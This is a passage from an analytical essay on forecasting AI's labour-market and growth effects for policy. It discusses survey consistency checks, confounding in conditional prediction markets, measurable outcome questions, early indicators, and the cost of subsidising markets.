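| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall |
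|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 10% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Economist B | 10% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 3.25% |
| Economist C | 40% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Median | 10% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Combining the first three medians gives 2.3%, but the median overall forecast is 2.7%. Organizers therefore have to test each person's answers separately. The rule applies to averages, but most surveys ask each person for a median.

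Karger and colleagues ran seven such checks and invited experts whose answers failed one to revise them. Those who spent substantial time on this could earn another $50. The organizers discarded answers only when a person's overall forecast fell outside the range of their three scenario forecasts. This test is loose, since someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%, should forecast 3.3% overall, but an answer of 2.1% would pass. The revisions and exclusions together changed little. For example, the economists' growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress went from 3.5% to 3.3%.

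A stricter survey could calculate the implied average and show it to participants as they type. Some would then revise whichever number was easiest to change, so organizers should also keep the original answers. This check can make answers more consistent, but it can't ensure that they are accurate.

### "If the tax passes"

Exchanges can also sell conditional forecasts. For example, a contract could pay $1 if a new tax on AI companies passes and unemployment exceeds 8%, and refund the buyer if the tax fails. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on using markets to choose policies, describes this refund rule and criticizes it because seeing that a tax has passed is different evidence from deciding to pass one.

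Imagine 100 equally likely futures. AI causes a wave of layoffs in 20 of them, and lawmakers are much more likely to pass the tax in those 20. There, the tax lowers the chance that unemployment rises above 8% from 60% to 40%, because it funds new jobs. In the other 80, unemployment stays below 8% whether or not the tax passes.

| | Wave of layoffs | No wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax passes | 15 futures | 15 futures | 30 |
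| Unemployment then exceeds 8% | 6 | 0 | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Tax fails | 5 futures | 65 futures | 70 |
| Unemployment then exceeds 8% | 3 | 0 | 3 of 70, or 4% |

Accurate traders would price the contract at 20 cents if the tax passes and at 4 cents if it fails, because layoffs cause both the tax and high unemployment. The tax itself makes high unemployment less likely. If lawmakers passed it in all 100 futures, unemployment would exceed 8% in 8 of them, compared with 12 if they never passed it. A minister looking only at the prices might wrongly conclude that the tax makes high unemployment five times as likely.

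*Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with the 2016 US election. In its example, whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both who wins and whether a nuclear attack follows, so a market on war "if Clinton wins" misleads voters. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* compares the mistake to inferring causation from an ordinary correlation.

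Robin Hanson, who has promoted such markets for decades, accepts the problem but thinks it is uncommon. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that prices mislead only when the people who decide know something that traders don't. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing exactly when the decision will be made, and randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. Because these rejections are random, they don't depend on the conditions that usually determine whether a policy is adopted. A reader of the post asked whether traders would also need contracts that apply only to the random cases. In the tax example they would, because in most possible futures without the tax, nobody wanted it.

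Choosing partly at random also protects traders' incentives. If the option with the best price is always adopted, contracts on the losing option are refunded, so a trader who knows that this option is underrated may earn nothing by saying so. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that giving each option some chance of being chosen can restore the reward for honest forecasts. Such a rule suits a city that approves hundreds of small projects. A parliament will not draw lots over a national tax, and one draw would teach it little anyway. It could instead pilot the income-support scheme in randomly chosen districts and ask forecasters to predict how outcomes there will differ from those in other districts. Even a successful pilot would not show the effects of the nationwide taxes that pay for the full scheme.

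Researchers can ask panels directly about a policy's effects. Karger and colleagues gave participants six policies and asked them to forecast growth and labor force participation in 2030 and 2050, first with none of the policies in force, then with exactly one. They told participants to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy. A market price can't exclude those circumstances. One policy was a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. The median economist expected it to leave growth unchanged and to lower participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points.

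The economists' forecasts don't seem to just reflect which policies they support. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy, though only 13.7% of them supported it. But nobody will ever learn how accurate these forecasts were, because the country will either adopt a policy or not, and we can't observe both outcomes.

Conditional forecasts from a panel don't necessarily isolate causes either. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the 4.2-point gap in participation between them isn't purely an effect of AI. For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow AI and also change employment.

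### Outcomes that someone can measure

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay in the newsletter Empiricrafting, sets four tests for a contract. People must be able to check the outcome, the statistic must exist in the same form until the contract settles, no trader should be able to influence it, and enough people must care about it. "AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double" fails the first test because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. Employment in an occupation passes the first three tests, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every year for about 830 occupations.

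A contract on jobs lost "because of AI" would be hard to settle, as studies of past data show. Karger and colleagues cite one that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Another found similar declines in Denmark, but they were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If researchers with detailed records disagree about what has already happened, an exchange can't expect a referee to settle the question in two hours.

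Question writers can better isolate AI's effect by choosing statistics that other causes affect less. Retirement lowers the labor force participation rate of all adults but hardly affects the rate for people aged 25 to 54. Recessions lower participation and output, whereas displacement by AI should come with rising output. A usable question might be whether participation among people aged 25 to 54 will be at least three percentage points lower in 2030 than in 2026, while real GDP is higher in 2030 than in 2028. A pandemic or a change in benefits could still make the answer yes. That would be a bigger problem for a tax aimed at AI than for the income-support scheme, which would help people however they lost their jobs.

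Another approach is to compare exposed occupations with the rest, since a recession affects both, though not equally. Workers who leave exposed occupations may take jobs in the others, which widens the gap without any further loss of work. The question writer also has to choose the list of exposed occupations in advance, and researchers' lists differ.

How a question should handle data revisions depends on its purpose. A market has to use an early figure so that it can pay its traders, but a ministry that wants to know who understood the economy should score its panel on a later, revised figure. The survey's GDP questions use FRED, a public database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as their source, but don't specify the date on which to read it.

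Small choices of wording can reverse the meaning of an answer. Karger and colleagues told participants to enter 0% for unemployment if the question became invalid, for example because no human was working or looking for work. A forecaster who became more worried that human work would end might therefore have had to lower part of her unemployment forecast. For GDP, participants were told to enter −100% if the question became invalid.

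The LEAP panel's organizers once mistook an expected share of panelists for a probability. The average panelist expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress at the end of 2030, and the organizers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which would be far above the government's 10% line. The corrected text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the figure as a share of panelists.

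### Indicators that arrive early

The government can postpone its decision, which is useful if an indicator's result would change what it decides. Suppose an indicator will cross some threshold within a year in 60% of the futures that need the scheme and in 20% of the others. If the probability that the scheme will be needed starts at 14%, a crossing raises it to 33% and no crossing lowers it to 7.5%. Building now gains $0.8 billion on average. Waiting, and building only after a crossing, gains about $1.2 billion, provided that the scheme would still be ready in time.

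Many statistics would not. The table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2030 in two of the scenarios.

| Indicator | Starting level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Yearly growth in labor productivity | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% (January 2025) | 61.5% | 59.3% |
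| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 6.0% (January 2024) | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Unemployment, all ages | 3.7% (January 2024) | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The two indicators that best separate the scenarios, AI's share of electricity use and the share of work hours assisted by AI, are the hardest to measure. No agency publishes the first, and the estimate of the second comes from a survey of 1,008 people and ranges from 1.3% to 5.4%. The unemployment rate is reliable, but a one-point difference is hard to distinguish from ordinary business cycle changes. A government that wanted early warning might learn more from funding a larger survey of AI use than from another panel of economists.

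Early results can also show who is forecasting well. Karger and colleagues asked for five short-term forecasts: unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in GDP and in labor productivity over the year to the end of 2026, and the annual recurring revenue of the top AI company in December 2026. The unemployment and inflation forecasts reveal little about anyone's understanding of AI, because an economist who expects explosive growth in the 2040s would have forecast much the same unemployment for March as other economists. The revenue forecast is more informative. Participants saw a starting figure of $10 billion, from June 2025. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July 2026, so the larger of the two had reached at least $50 billion.

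Forecasters can do reasonably well on questions like these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results a year later. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the best system scored 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Such results test only part of the forecast, which is an objection to using them to weight a panel. Someone who correctly forecast AI companies' revenue has shown some understanding of capability and adoption, but not of whether displaced bookkeepers find other work. Organizers could score the two topics separately, using adoption surveys for the first and employment by occupation for the second, and give each person a separate weight for each topic. Even then, they could learn little about the 2040s from a few years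 of data.

### Paying for better answers

The Empiricrafting essay proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and donors pay for markets on AI's effects, including employment and wages by occupation one, two and five years ahead. Such markets barely exist because few firms want to insure against these outcomes, and traders won't wait years for a small profit. A sponsor can offer to both buy and sell, at the risk of losing money, or pay others to keep their buying and selling prices close together. According to the essay, nobody knows how large the payments must be.

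A rough estimate is possible for an automated market maker. Under a formula that Hanson devised, a trader who moves the price from *q* to *r* receives

*b* ln(*r*/*q*) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't,

where a negative result is a loss and *b* sets the size of the subsidy. Suppose the price starts at 10 cents and 100 hours of research, at the survey's rate of $100 an hour, would show that the true chance is 20%. The researcher's expected profit from moving the price to 20 cents is 0.044*b*, so *b* has to be about $225,000 to cover the $10,000 of work. The sponsor would pay out that $10,000 on average, but could lose up to $519,000 if the event happened. Keeping that sum in reserve for five years would cost another $112,000 in lost interest at 4%, unless the exchange paid interest on it.

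At $10,000 each, contracts on 830 occupations at three horizons would cost about $25 million, plus the interest. That is much less than the $0.4 billion that one good indicator was worth to the government in the example, but much more than current incentives. A Metaculus employee commenting on the essay said the prize pool for the site's whole labor tournament was $35,000, of which $30,000 rewards accuracy.

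Subsidies can increase trading in a prediction market without adding information. Traders can collect payments for posting close buy and sell prices without doing any research, and another commenter warned that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market whose prices seem certain but add nothing new. AI companies that sponsored markets would also be paying for forecasts that affect how governments regulate them. Public funding would avoid that conflict. It also makes sense because anyone can see the price for free, which gives each private sponsor a reason to let someone else pay.

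When outcomes are expensive to establish, organizers can check a random sample of them. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific findings would hold up, where researchers could repeat only a few of the studies. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the organizers multiply the payoffs on the selected studies by 20, and the other markets pay nothing. On average, a trader then earns as much from an accurate forecast as if every study were checked. A government could ask how much of the job loss in each of 100 occupations was due to AI, then commission careful studies of five chosen at random. Cautious traders may dislike a bet that usually pays nothing, and careful studies may still disagree. Sampling also doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome in 2050.

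The remaining option is to score people against other people's answers. Half of a panel might forecast growth in 2050, with each member paid according to how close her forecast is to the other half's average. This scheme needs no outcome, but it penalizes dissent. An economist who believes that explosive growth has a 30% chance, but expects the other half to say 10%, gets a better score by answering 10%. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) examines a more sophisticated version, a market that settles without an outcome. It concludes that traders have reason to be truthful only if they share a common prior, meaning that they would all hold the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence. People often disagree about AI and growth even when they know the same evidence.

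Scoring against a later panel is less circular, because the later panel will have seen more evidence. LEAP already collects the data for this. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a question it first asked them in summer 2025 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Organizers could reward the 2025 forecasts that came closest to the 2026 answers, but this would reward predicting how experts change their minds. Recession forecasters tend to revise too little at a time, and if AI panels do the same, the best score would go to someone who predicted that the panel would revise too little.
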